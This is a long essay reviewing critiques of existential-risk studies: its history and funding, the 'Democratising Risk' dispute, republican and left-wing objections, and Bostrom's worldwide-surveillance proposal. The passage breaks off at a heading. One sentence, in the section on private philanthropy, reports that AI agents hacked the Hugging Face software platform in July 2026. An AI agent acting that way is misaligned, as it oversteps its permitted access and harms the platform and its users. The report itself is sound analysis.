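# The charge that existential-risk studies neglects power, politics and the state

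## What existential-risk studies is, and what its critics say it leaves out

Existential-risk studies is the academic study of how humanity might go extinct or permanently lose its long-term prospects, and what could prevent either outcome. Its researchers work on nuclear war, pandemics, artificial intelligence, climate change, volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts, and often compare these dangers. The field took shape in the early 2000s and remains small. Political scientists, political philosophers and some of its own researchers object that it neglects power, politics and the state. This objection combines several complaints that need different evidence.

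### How the field arose

Scientists worried about human extinction well before existential-risk studies became a field. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) begins the modern story with researchers on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. In June 1945 some of them backed the Franck report, which predicted a costly nuclear arms race and argued against a surprise attack on Japan. Members of the same circle founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* because they believed that politicians would act responsibly only under public pressure. In Britain the philosopher Bertrand Russell helped set up a mass campaign for nuclear disarmament and a smaller group devoted to civil disobedience. Martin Luther King saw disarmament as inseparable from racial equality. Though they disagreed about much else, all of them treated the bomb as a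 political problem rather than one to leave to technicians.

Existential-risk studies had different origins. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) introduced the term and the definition that most later writers start from. Bostrom, then a philosopher at Yale, and several other early researchers were transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. They feared that the technologies they hoped for might kill everyone first. In 2005 Bostrom became director of Oxford's new Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in April 2024. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the programmer Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. Tallinn had made a fortune as a co-founder of Skype and was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic.

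Much of the money that followed came through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how a given donation or career can do the most good. In a history reprinted in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024), S. J. Beard and Emile Torres write that the movement supported existing institutes and helped to found new ones, and that by about 2020 a large share of the field's scholars, perhaps a majority, shared its convictions. They also suggest that some researchers may have kept their criticisms to themselves for fear of losing funding.

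According to the same history, researchers from disaster studies, the earth sciences, law and public policy began joining the field in the late 2010s. Many of them had no interest in transhumanism, and some were hostile to it. They paid more attention to how societies and ecosystems fail and less to the value of a distant future. A criticism of the field that applies to a 2002 paper may therefore not apply at all to one from 2018.

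In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched a bibliographic database for documents that use either of the field's two main terms. They found 3,437 and grouped the relevant ones by the references they share. The field's output rose from around ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Authors in the United States and Britain contribute about 60 per cent of the publications, and about three quarters of the authors are men. In most years, about a quarter of the publications concern AI.

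### Existential risk, global catastrophic risk and longtermism

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect (one person, a locality or the whole world) and by whether the victims could recover. A stolen car is a personal, endurable risk, while genocide is a local, terminal one. Existential risks are both global and terminal. An adverse outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

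A global catastrophic risk is a risk of enormous worldwide loss of life, whether or not humanity recovers. Some writers set the threshold at a tenth of the world's population, while others leave it vague. An existential risk differs in that the damage would be permanent. Bostrom judged that a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years would be horrible but endurable, whereas a world dictatorship that could never fall might count as an existential disaster. From the standpoint of humankind as a whole, he described even the world wars as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

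Bostrom's definition counts the loss of humanity's potential as an existential disaster. A peaceful humanity that never again developed a new technology would therefore have suffered one, because it would have missed the future he thought it could have. Someone who does not share his picture of that future has no reason to call this outcome a disaster. Jehn and colleagues report that scholars nonetheless tend to agree on three cases: extinction, a permanent global collapse of society, and a dystopian world regime that nobody can remove.

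Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the most important one. The argument for it rests largely on the number of people who could live in the future. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity lasted another ten million years on Earth, some 500 trillion people might be born. If their lives matter as much as present ones, the worst thing about extinction is that none of those people would exist, and even a small cut in its probability is worth a great deal. A person can study existential risk without being a longtermist, since preventing the deaths of eight billion living people is reason enough.

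### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response

Disaster researchers divide risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response, so the trigger is only part of their explanation for a disaster. Some of the newer literature on existential risk has adopted this scheme.

Suppose a very large volcano erupts. The eruption is the hazard, the event that sets off the harm. Its particles spread through the upper atmosphere and dim the sunlight over much of the world's farmland. This contact between the event and something people depend on is the exposure. The vulnerability is whatever makes people liable to suffer once exposed, which here is a food system with thin reserves and deliveries timed to the day. The response is what people do about the danger. Researchers use the term "response risk" for the danger that a countermeasure itself causes harm. For example, a government that bans grain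 exports to feed its own citizens may starve its neighbours.

The harm a volcanic eruption does depends partly on human decisions, such as how much grain to store. In a chapter of Beard and Hobson's anthology, Lara Mani and colleagues compare the locations of active volcanoes with those of the world's manufacturing and transport bottlenecks. They conclude that even a fairly weak eruption could cause global harm if it struck near certain bottlenecks. On this view, the danger depends heavily on where people have put factories and transport routes, and therefore on who had the authority to put them there.

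The scheme has a place for political questions, which a simple causal chain from volcano to famine does not, but using it does not by itself make an analysis political. A researcher can describe "vulnerability" in terms of crop yields and shipping times and never mention a ministry or a company.

### Power, the state and technocracy

Critics who say that the field ignores power may mean any of three kinds, which the political theorist Steven Lukes distinguished in the 1970s. Power over decisions is the ability to get one's way when an issue is being decided. A president who alone may order a nuclear launch has it to an extreme degree. Power over the agenda is the ability to keep an issue from coming up at all, which is harder to observe because its effect is that nothing happens. If researchers hold back criticism to keep a donor's goodwill, the donor has this kind of power, perhaps without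 wanting it. Lukes added power over what people want, which works by shaping beliefs and wishes so that nobody thinks to object. Beard and Bronson give a possible example in their account of how a small number of vested interests spread misinformation about climate change and so weakened the public response to it.

In a widely used definition, the sociologist Max Weber described the state as the organisation that successfully claims the sole right to use force within a territory. A theory of the state should also explain whose interests governments serve, why they build dangerous weapons or disregard warnings, and under what conditions they give up powers.

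Technocracy is rule by experts whose authority rests on knowledge rather than on election or consent. It can exist even when scientists don't hold office. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, point to earlier interview studies in which officials who deal with science turned choices about values into complicated technical decisions. Treated this way, a choice about values looks like a calculation, and nobody has to take responsibility for it.

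### Four claims inside one charge

The charge against existential-risk studies contains at least four claims:

1. Its researchers treat risk as a technical optimisation problem.
2. They ignore who creates the risks and who gains from them.
3. They favour remedies that elites would design and run.
4. They lack a theory of the state.

The founding paper offers some support for the optimisation claim. In it, Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, which he named Maxipok, to "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. In a later calculation, which Beard and Torres quote, he supposed that the future might hold 10^54 years of life and gave that estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being right. Even so, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10^-20, would bring an expected gain of 10^54 × 10^-2 × 10^-20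 = 10^32 years of life, far more than the combined lifespans of a billion people. A gain that large outweighs almost any other consideration in the calculation.

An optimisation problem also assumes one chooser with one goal, whereas politics begins when several choosers disagree. Bostrom remarked in parentheses that how much "we" can affect depends on how we define "we", then discussed which technologies to speed up and which to slow down. He did, however, present Maxipok as a suggestion for setting priorities and explicitly acknowledged other moral objectives. To support the claim, critics need evidence beyond the rule itself, namely cases in which the arithmetic displaced a political judgement that ought to have been made.

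The claim about who creates risk and who gains can partly be checked by counting publications. Jehn and colleagues found no document that explicitly examines conflict between great powers as a global catastrophic risk, and the share of work in their governance group has fallen steadily since the field's first decade. Their search caught only writing that uses the field's own terms, so it missed most of the older literature on nuclear war and all of the relevant political science that goes by other names. For a critic, at least, Torres's proposed classification of the agents who might cause an existential catastrophe, once powerful enough technology exists, is stronger evidence. It includes apocalyptic terrorists, radical environmentalists and opponents of technology, people who want to end humanity on moral grounds, idiosyncratic individuals, and a machine superintelligence with the wrong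 values, but no governments, armies or companies. However, Beard and Bronson, who are themselves existential-risk researchers, state plainly that a handful of decision-makers control the world's nuclear weapons.

Bostrom's 2002 paper proposes both elite and democratic remedies. He imagined that one laboratory had built a machine able to assemble almost anything atom by atom, that others would soon follow, and that self-replicating weapons would be much easier to make than defences against them. Responsible states would agree to regulate the machine, press the remaining states to join and, if persuasion failed, use force, even against a country that had attacked nobody. He also listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously. But he called too for costs to be shared fairly between all people, for public awareness so that political debate becomes possible, and for traditions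 that help democracies to prosper. He did not say who would decide that the emergency had arrived, or who could overrule them.

That gap leads to the claim that the field neglects the state. Bostrom does discuss states in his paper. He counts a repressive world government among the existential risks, and he treats states as rivals in arms races, from the American and Soviet nuclear build-up to a possible contest in nanotechnology, where each side might have strong incentives to keep arming and to strike first. Elsewhere he describes a state as a rescuer that acts "for its own and the common interest". But these passages are mostly about how states behave towards one another. Bostrom gives no general account of how governments work internally, so he does not explain what would make one a tyrant and another a rescuer. Nathan and Hyams show why such an account would be useful. They interviewed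 16 people with roles in governing AI or biotechnology, including civil servants in Britain, the United States Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and found widespread doubt that present arrangements would cope with a catastrophe. They ask whether this weakness comes from the basic structure of political institutions, such as built-in incentives to think short-term. If it does, new agencies will have the same weakness; otherwise, new agencies and procedures may be enough.

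One of these claims can be true without the others. A researcher might study arms manufacturers in detail and still want a committee of experts to deal with them, or might distrust experts without having any theory of why governments behave as they do. Each claim could also be true without seriously undermining the field's work. A toxicologist who measures what a poison does to the liver needs no theory of the chemical industry, and defenders of the field can say that they too are doing one part of a shared job. Critics have a good reply only where the omission leads researchers to underestimate a risk or overestimate the safety of a remedy.

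### Reforming the field or rejecting its aims

The critics want different things. Some accept that human extinction deserves study but want it studied differently. For example, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who named the field's founding outlook the "techno-utopian approach", ask for a more diverse and democratic field. Their essay appears in Beard and Hobson's anthology alongside the work of the researchers they want to persuade.

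Others reject the aim of producing as much value as possible over the whole future. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that making people happy is morally good but creating more happy people is morally neutral. On that view, most of the 500 trillion possible future people drop out of the calculation. Amia Srinivasan, writing about effective altruism, doubted that anyone should judge ethical life from such an impersonal standpoint. Someone could hold either view and still care about a catastrophe that kills people who are already alive.

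A sound theory of the state would largely answer a reformer's criticism, but someone who thinks the goal itself is mistaken could accept the same theory and conclude that it had made a bad project more effective. The next eleven sections each discuss one case and which of the four claims it bears on.

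## "Democratising Risk" (2021): the critique from inside the field

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer, of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Luke Kemp, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, published *Democratising Risk*, a long criticism of their own field. Cremer and Kemp (2021) welcomed the academic study of human extinction as overdue but objected to the field's founding outlook, which they thought passed off an unusual moral view as risk analysis and treated dangerous technologies as if nobody had decided to build them. Their paper mostly concerns two of the four claims: that the field ignores who creates the risks, and that it favours remedies run by elites. They warn that governments abuse emergencies, but they offer no general theory of the state.

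### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp used the name "techno-utopian approach" for a combination of transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being across everyone who ever lives, so they count each additional happy person as a gain.

Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10^16 future people if humanity stays on Earth. One of Bostrom's estimates is 10^58, which assumes that our descendants settle space and run simulated minds on computers. These transhumanist assumptions increase the estimate by a factor of 10^42, and strong longtermism implies a duty to that larger future that can outrank the needs of people alive now.

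"Democratising Risk" describes the approach it criticises as an ideal type, a simplified model of a family of views, much as "capitalism" covers many different economies. Not every writer it has in mind accepts every part of it. To show the approach's influence, the paper compares cit​ation counts. By May 2021 other authors had cited Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk 1,046 times, against 24 for a 2018 paper that sorted risks by vulnerability and exposure. The comparison is imperfect, as "Democratising Risk" acknowledges, because the 2018 paper had had only three years to collect citations and critics who cite Bostrom add to his total.

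Some readers replied that no such approach existed, or that it did not dominate the field. Another complained that "utopian" is derogatory and misrepresents how optimistic these researchers are. The label is loaded, but a harder problem would remain with a neutral one, because an objection to the combination of views may not apply to someone who holds only some of them. A researcher who wants to prevent extinction but has no interest in digital minds can accept every criticism of transhumanism without changing their work.

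### Defining disaster by lost value

In 2013 Bostrom revised his definition of existential risk to cover extinction and the permanent loss of the potential for "desirable future development". He tied that potential to technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. A peaceful but technologically stagnant world therefore counts as an existential catastrophe, as does a nuclear war that kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put the two in the same category.

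In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential risk as one that threatens humanity's long-term potential. He tried to leave the question of value open by proposing that people work out what that potential is after they have reduced the risks. Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can reduce the risks to humanity's potential without some idea of what it is. Ord also counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe, which makes sense if our potential lies in technology but much less sense if it lies in virtue, freedom or equality. Unlike Ord, Bostrom stated his values openly, so readers can reject them.

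"Democratising Risk" concedes that an asteroid strike would remove nearly every future anyone might want, so people don't need to agree on the best future before trying to prevent a strike. Its objection applies mainly to outcomes short of extinction. Definitions of existential risk give an analyst little help with these outcomes, because they don't specify how much potential humanity must lose, or how likely the loss must be before it counts as a risk.

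Expected-value calculations can hide this vagueness behind numbers. Cremer and Kemp use a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but the reward is so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the value of the wallet, so the victim hands it over. An astronomically valuable future can justify spending on almost any conceivable threat in the same way. Researchers usually reply that the chance of disaster from AI is not tiny. Cremer and Kemp answer that this reply works for AI only if the estimates are sound, and that it gives no guidance on more far-fetched dangers.

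Another reply is that people with ordinary values would set much the same priorities. One reader imagined someone who wants eight billion unmodified humans to live happily on Earth for another 100,000 years, and who gives each future person 1 per cent of the weight of a living one. If lives last 80 years, that future contains 1,250 generations and 10 trillion people. Together they count for as much as 100 billion living people, more than twelve times the present population. Someone with these values would put a very high priority on preventing extinction without being a transhumanist or a strong longtermist.

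The example works for extinction but not for technological stagnation, which this person could cheerfully accept and which Bostrom's definition counts as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp had allowed that many moral theories give reasons to fear extinction, but they denied that these theories also support strong longtermism. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, for example, holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of births.

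### A minority view

Cremer and Kemp cite a survey to show how few people share the techno-utopian outlook. In it, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its results. Total utilitarianism is one form of utilitarianism, which is itself one form of consequentialism, so the share who are total utilitarians must be smaller. They also cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men and the median age was in the early thirties.

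This evidence is too weak to establish their conclusion. Philosophers have no consensus on moral theory, as Cremer and Kemp note, so a share below a quarter does not make consequentialism unusual among them. The transhumanist survey describes the association's members and cannot show how many other people agree with them. Studies of the public have found some support for adding happy people to the world, but it depends on the context and, in one case, heavily on the wording. It still seems very likely that the full combination of views is rare, though nobody had measured it.

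Several readers objected that a view is not more likely to be wrong because few people hold it. They pointed out that a few centuries ago most people held views about women, animals and other races that now seem abhorrent, and that reformers such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill were right to oppose them. Others answered that most minority opinions are wrong and that we remember the ones that won. One added that Bentham argued against his own privileges, whereas billionaires fund the spread of longtermism. Cremer and Kemp had already written that the popularity of a view does not show whether it is true, but they thought it risky to rely on one rare view when nobody knows which is right.

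Another reader suggested that under moral uncertainty each outlook does best if its supporters concentrate on what they care about most. Longtermists would then be over-represented in existential-risk research, just as people with other outlooks would be in most other fields, and everyone would gain. The reader also argued that ordinary politics is undemocratic towards future people, because it will affect them and they have no vote. Specialisation is a good defence of a research field but a weaker defence of a lobby, because a policy such as worldwide surveillance, which Bostrom had discussed in 2019, would affect people who never shared the specialists' values.

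Cremer and Kemp anticipated the objection that scholars only write papers. They pointed out that the UN Secretary-General had adopted the term "existential risk" in a report on his plans, that Boris Johnson, as prime minister, had cited Ord, and that a London think-tank was passing advice from leading researchers to the British government. A defender can still reply that governments consult many other people before they act, and this influence does fall well short of control. But it is enough to make the values behind the advice a matter of public concern.

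### Technology as something that just happens

Cremer and Kemp quote estimates that natural hazards have at most about a 0.05 per cent chance of ending humanity in a given century. Ord put the total chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Nearly all of the difference comes from things people make or do, so Cremer and Kemp ask why the field so seldom studies how to stop people making them.

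Their explanation is technological determinism. Bostrom had conjectured that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability unless technological development stops altogether. Others hold a subtler version, in which military and economic competition all but guarantees that someone will build any technology that confers a large strategic advantage. Many effective altruists think that attempts at control are unlikely to succeed and so are a poor use of money. With all three views, researchers rarely treat stopping a technology as a serious option. They instead recommend "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies so that they arrive before the dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp see no reason to think that governments could manage the order of many linked inventions more easily than they could ban a few.

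A researcher who expects a technology to arrive regardless has little reason to ask which company or ministry wants it, or how people might avoid depending on it. Cremer and Kemp think this is why the field concentrates on hazards and gives less attention to exposure and to the political and economic causes of risk. Their example of what this approach misses is the coal-fired steam engine. Early in the Industrial Revolution, water mills were more reliable and efficient than steam engines, but steam replaced them because it let factory owners set up in towns, where there were plenty of desperate workers.

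"Democratising Risk" also gives an example of successful restraint. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies. After a 1976 treaty prohibited hostile uses of environmental modification, research on it seems to have dwindled.

Neither case proves that governments could halt something as valuable as advanced AI. The history of steam shows owners choosing between technologies, not a state forbidding one, and weather control may never have promised much of an advantage. But Cremer and Kemp need only show that the question is open, not that bans always work. They persuaded at least one reader of this, a grant adviser who came to put less weight on determinism but still expected AI to be hard to stop because economic pressure is strong and research is spread over many countries.

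"Democratising Risk" also noted that researchers who favoured restrictions in biology seldom proposed them for AI. It suggested that the reason may be that bans are easier to enforce in biology, or that AI is central to the future techno-utopians hope for and experiments that make viruses more dangerous are not. The contrast is less sharp now. Jaan Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor who co-founded the Cambridge centre, lists speed limits, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches for AI among his funding priorities.

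### Separating the study of extinction from its ethics

Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the field's work into four areas. For a nuclear war, research on catastrophic risk would cover how likely the war is and how many people would starve afterwards, and research on extinction risk would cover whether the survivors might die out. "Extinction ethics" would cover what, if anything, makes their dying out bad, and "existential ethics" would cover how the kinds of society that survivors might build compare. A crop scientist could then estimate how many people would starve without first deciding whether a small farming society that lasted for ever would be a tragedy.

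The division would prevent a common mistake. Journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of extinction, although it also covers collapses and dictatorships that some people would survive. The division would also let researchers who disagree about the distant future use each other's results.

No study of existential risk can exclude values altogether, and Cremer and Kemp don't claim otherwise. Anyone choosing between countermeasures has to decide which risks are worth taking. Permanent tyranny is a harder case, because nobody can identify a tyranny without a view about what makes a society bad. A field that only counted deaths could contribute little on the subject, though many political critics regard permanent tyranny as one of the gravest dangers. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with the dystopias that most moral theories reject. They want citizens to deliberate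 on decisions that affect everyone, a proposal that depends on their wider argument for democracy.

### Who pays for the field

In a footnote, Cremer and Kemp listed the field's main sources of funding as of 1 December 2021, which they offered as an indication rather than a full account.

| What the money supported | Amount | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| Founding of the Future of Life Institute | $10 million | Elon Musk |
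| An AI safety programme at the same institute | $25 million | Vitalik Buterin, among others |
| Future of Humanity Institute | over $14 million | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $55 million | Open Philanthropy |
| Projects on global catastrophic risks | over $37 million | Open Philanthropy |
| Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness | $99 million | Open Philanthropy |
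| Potential risks from AI, not all of them existential | $196 million | Open Philanthropy |

The last three rows total about $332 million and may include the institute grants listed above them. Most of this money came from one couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its chief executive reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) that it directed over $1 billion that year across all its causes, which also include global health and farm animals. Its public grants for AI safety and related risks came to about $400 million, more in one year than the $332 million it had given by the end of 2021. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, put its expected giving for 2026 at $2 billion.

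The field now depends less on the money of a single household. Tuna said in a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a university centre on philanthropy, that the team had at first mostly helped her and Moskovitz give away their own money. In 2025 other donors supplied more than $200 million. But much of the new money will probably come from one industry. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away a tenth each year, they would give nearly $40 billion a year, and some of it would fund research into the dangers posed by the companies that made them rich.

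The institutes have not grown with the money. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Cremer worked, had rich donors when it closed in 2024. The institute says Oxford's philosophy faculty froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and then declined to renew its staff's contracts. A second Oxford centre, the Global Priorities Institute, closed at the end of July 2025. Kemp's centre at Cambridge survives inside a larger institute. In July 2026 it was hiring a teacher for a new master's degree in global risk and resilience, according to a job advertisement, the University of Cambridge's *Unestablished Teaching Associate (Fixed Term)* (2026). Donors evidently do not decide everything, since a university faculty could shut an institute they were willing to fund.

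### What happened to the draft

When they released the paper, the two authors also described how colleagues had received it. The published text was the twenty-eighth version. More than 20 people had reviewed it, and the authors had picked about half of them because they were likely to disagree. Many effective altruists argued courteously and improved the paper. Others accused the authors of poor scholarship and bad intentions. Some insisted that the field already welcomed criticism and that the techno-utopian approach did not exist. According to the authors, these people then tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. The authors said that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the dispute, and that several people who thanked them in private did not want to be named.

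Cremer and Kemp named none of these people, so outsiders cannot check the account. Nor did Cremer and Kemp know whether the fear of funders was justified. Two people with a say in grants replied in public. One offered to pay for more criticism, and the other promised to count well-argued dissent in an applicant's favour. Staff at the Global Priorities Institute later published papers with titles such as *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*. When Beard and Hobson reprinted *Democratising Risk* in their anthology, Cremer and Kemp (2024) added a summary with a sharper accusation, that the approach suits elites who are themselves adding to existential risk.

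Critics could clearly publish, but that does not show how many others decided against writing. Fear can deter people even from criticism that the donor would have welcomed, and this deterrence is power over the agenda in Lukes's sense.

The authors wanted effective altruists to break up the large funding bodies, publish how they reach funding decisions and protect whistle-blowers. One reader pointed out that only the donors could break up their own foundations, and asked why they would hand money to people with different aims.

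### Power that nobody can overrule

The political theorist Gwilym David Blunt argues in *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and the Problem of Arbitrary Power* that the donors' good intentions are irrelevant. He writes as a republican, which in political philosophy means someone who thinks people are unfree whenever another person has uncontrolled power over them. He imagines a kindly billionaire who offers you a much better life if you become his slave, and who promises to use his power only for your benefit. Blunt would refuse, because anything he enjoyed under the arrangement would be a privilege that the billionaire could withdraw.

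Blunt tests the argument on a hard case, the Gates Foundation. It spends about $5 billion a year, roughly as much as Australia's foreign aid, and was warning about pandemics long before Covid-19. Blunt accepts that it does good work and may do it better because it faces fewer constraints than a state. But he says that people defend efficient dictators in the same way, and that we don't accept the risk of a Caligula for the chance of a Marcus Aurelius. His other example is FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable fund had committed $160 million to various causes before the company collapsed in 2022 amid accusations of fraud. Leading effective altruists blamed the founder's character, but Blunt blames a movement that had no theory of power and few checks on it, and he praises Cremer for proposing some.

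The slavery comparison overstates the power a grant gives a donor. Unlike a slave, a researcher can turn down the money and leave without losing any legal rights. The comparison is more accurate where one donor dominates a small field, since a researcher who refuses the money may have to give up the work. It is more accurate still where a foundation's choices affect people who never applied for anything.

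In defence of private giving, Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that philanthropy is at its best with causes that have a strong ethical case but would never win a majority. He also argued that it can build expertise on AI before governments are ready to regulate, and that companies should not be left to regulate themselves. He gave the example of Redwood Research, an AI safety group that Coefficient helped to start. When AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood to help analyse the breach. That record is a good answer to Cremer and Kemp's complaint that the field favoured speculative dangers such as AI over better-documented ones. It only partly answers Blunt, who asks for checks on donors, not a referendum on every grant. Outside auditors or an appeals process would leave room for unpopular causes.

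### Two critics from the left

Cremer and Kemp want to repair existential-risk studies. Critics further to the left doubt that repair is possible while the field leaves capitalism alone.

Davidson (2022), in *Extinctiopolitics*, argues that Bostrom and Ord practise a distinctive kind of politics, which aims to optimise humanity's future life by predicting and preventing whatever might end it. He borrows Freud's idea of a screen memory, which stands in for something more disturbing and hides it. He says images of human extinction call to mind real disasters such as the climate crisis but hide the social conditions that cause them, and so both acknowledge and repress the ecological destruction he attributes to capitalism.

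Davidson's reading would explain why a wealthy industrialist might be more comfortable thinking about rogue machines than about carbon emissions. It is hard to test, though, because it can treat a researcher who discusses climate change as acknowledging the problem and one who doesn't as repressing it. It also fits Bostrom better than Beard and Bronson, who wrote openly about the vested interests behind climate misinformation. Davidson also presents the one-in-six figure as the chance of extinction, the mistake that Cremer and Kemp found in the press.

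The philosopher Alice Crary (2023) objects to the method itself. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, she argues that longtermists, like effective altruists before them, try to compare amounts of well-being from no particular point of view. This lets them assess a vaccine or a new source of clean energy, but not how a history of racism or dispossession keeps producing the suffering they measure, because understanding that requires knowledge of particular institutions and the people who live under them. Crary thinks this omission explains longtermism's success with the rich, who can set out to save the world without being asked where their money came from. She adds that tax exemptions let private foundations spend money that voters could otherwise have directed, with almost no public control.

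The point about tax is strong, and it applies to any large foundation, whatever its philosophy. Her explanation of the movement's success is less convincing. An idea can appeal to rich people and still be true, and Tallinn wants to restrict an industry he has invested in, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the movement's ideas never threaten its donors.

In defence of the method, the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer have replied that nothing in principle prevents effective altruists from evaluating social movements or using sociologists' qualitative evidence. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, has called for systemic change and for companies like Shell to go out of business. Crary dismisses this as empty rhetoric, because MacAskill then advises readers to donate to effective charities. The publications of the Global Priorities Institute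 partly support both sides. The institute has published six papers in political philosophy, including work on economic inequality, institutional reform and experiments in an unjust society, so the method does not rule such subjects out. But it has published about forty on the ethics of future generations.

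## Bostrom's proposal for worldwide surveillance

Cremer and Kemp used Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) as an example of how far the field might go to avert catastrophe. Bostrom asked what humanity would have to do if some future invention let almost anyone destroy civilisation, and his answer included continuously monitoring everyone on Earth. Critics read the paper as a policy agenda, while defenders read it as a conditional argument. The dispute bears mainly on two of the four claims, that the field favours remedies run by elites and that it has no theory of the state.

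### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. He thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

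Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. He imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. If a government closed its physics departments, scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. Sooner or later extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities.

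The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
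- People and states have varied motives. Many pursue money, power or status, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Such an event would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one. Bostrom regards whether the hypothesis is true as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

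In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen shows how a world might be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands. Ordinary fires would not burn there, so its inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and once they learned enough chemistry, anyone could set the whole surface alight. The example weakens the argument that we would have noticed a black ball by now, though it doesn't make the hypothesis likely on Earth, and Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations.

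### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom calls the case of the home-made bomb "easy nukes", or Type 1. In such a case, too many people are able to cause mass destruction, and some of them will do so. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, or more than 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. Even a biological agent that took five semi-skilled people a year to produce would qualify as Type 1 if a single release could kill billions.

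In the "safe first strike" scenario (Type 2a), the danger comes from governments with ordinary motives. During the Cold War, missile submarines helped assure each superpower that it could retaliate after an attack, so neither had much to gain from attacking first. If one side had learned to track every submarine, striking first might have looked like the only way to survive.

In "worse global warming" (Type 2b), a great many people each do a little harm. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, everyday driving, farming and manufacturing might have warmed the planet by 15 or 20 degrees.

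The last kind, "surprising strangelets" (Type 0), is an accident that even careful and well-coordinated people would not foresee, such as a physics experiment that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider this accident extremely unlikely, but experts have miscalculated before. Scientists predicted that an American nuclear test in 1954 would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

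### From four responses to two

Bostrom considers four responses: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. Ending all invention would require control over inventive activity everywhere, and permanent stagnation is itself an existential catastrophe by his definition. He does favour differential technological development, such as slowing work on cheaper uranium enrichment and speeding up disease monitoring. This gains time, but it fails where a weapon has no practical defence.

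Changing people's motives does surprisingly little to reduce the risk from easily made weapons. Suppose a new weapon would devastate civilisation if enough people were willing to use it, and that the number needed could be anything from one to 100,000, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the apocalyptic residual, the group of people willing to use such a weapon, reduces it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of a factor of ten. The range covers five factors of ten, so the chance of devastation falls by only 0.3 ÷ 5, or about 6 percentage points. The range is invented, but the result fits Bostrom's suggestion that halving the residual might cut this kind of risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

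The remaining options are policing for individuals and global governance for states, and some dangers require both. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single country without adequate controls would endanger all the others. Bostrom writes that a state which refused to monitor its people, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, would be a "delinquent member of the international community".

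### The freedom tag

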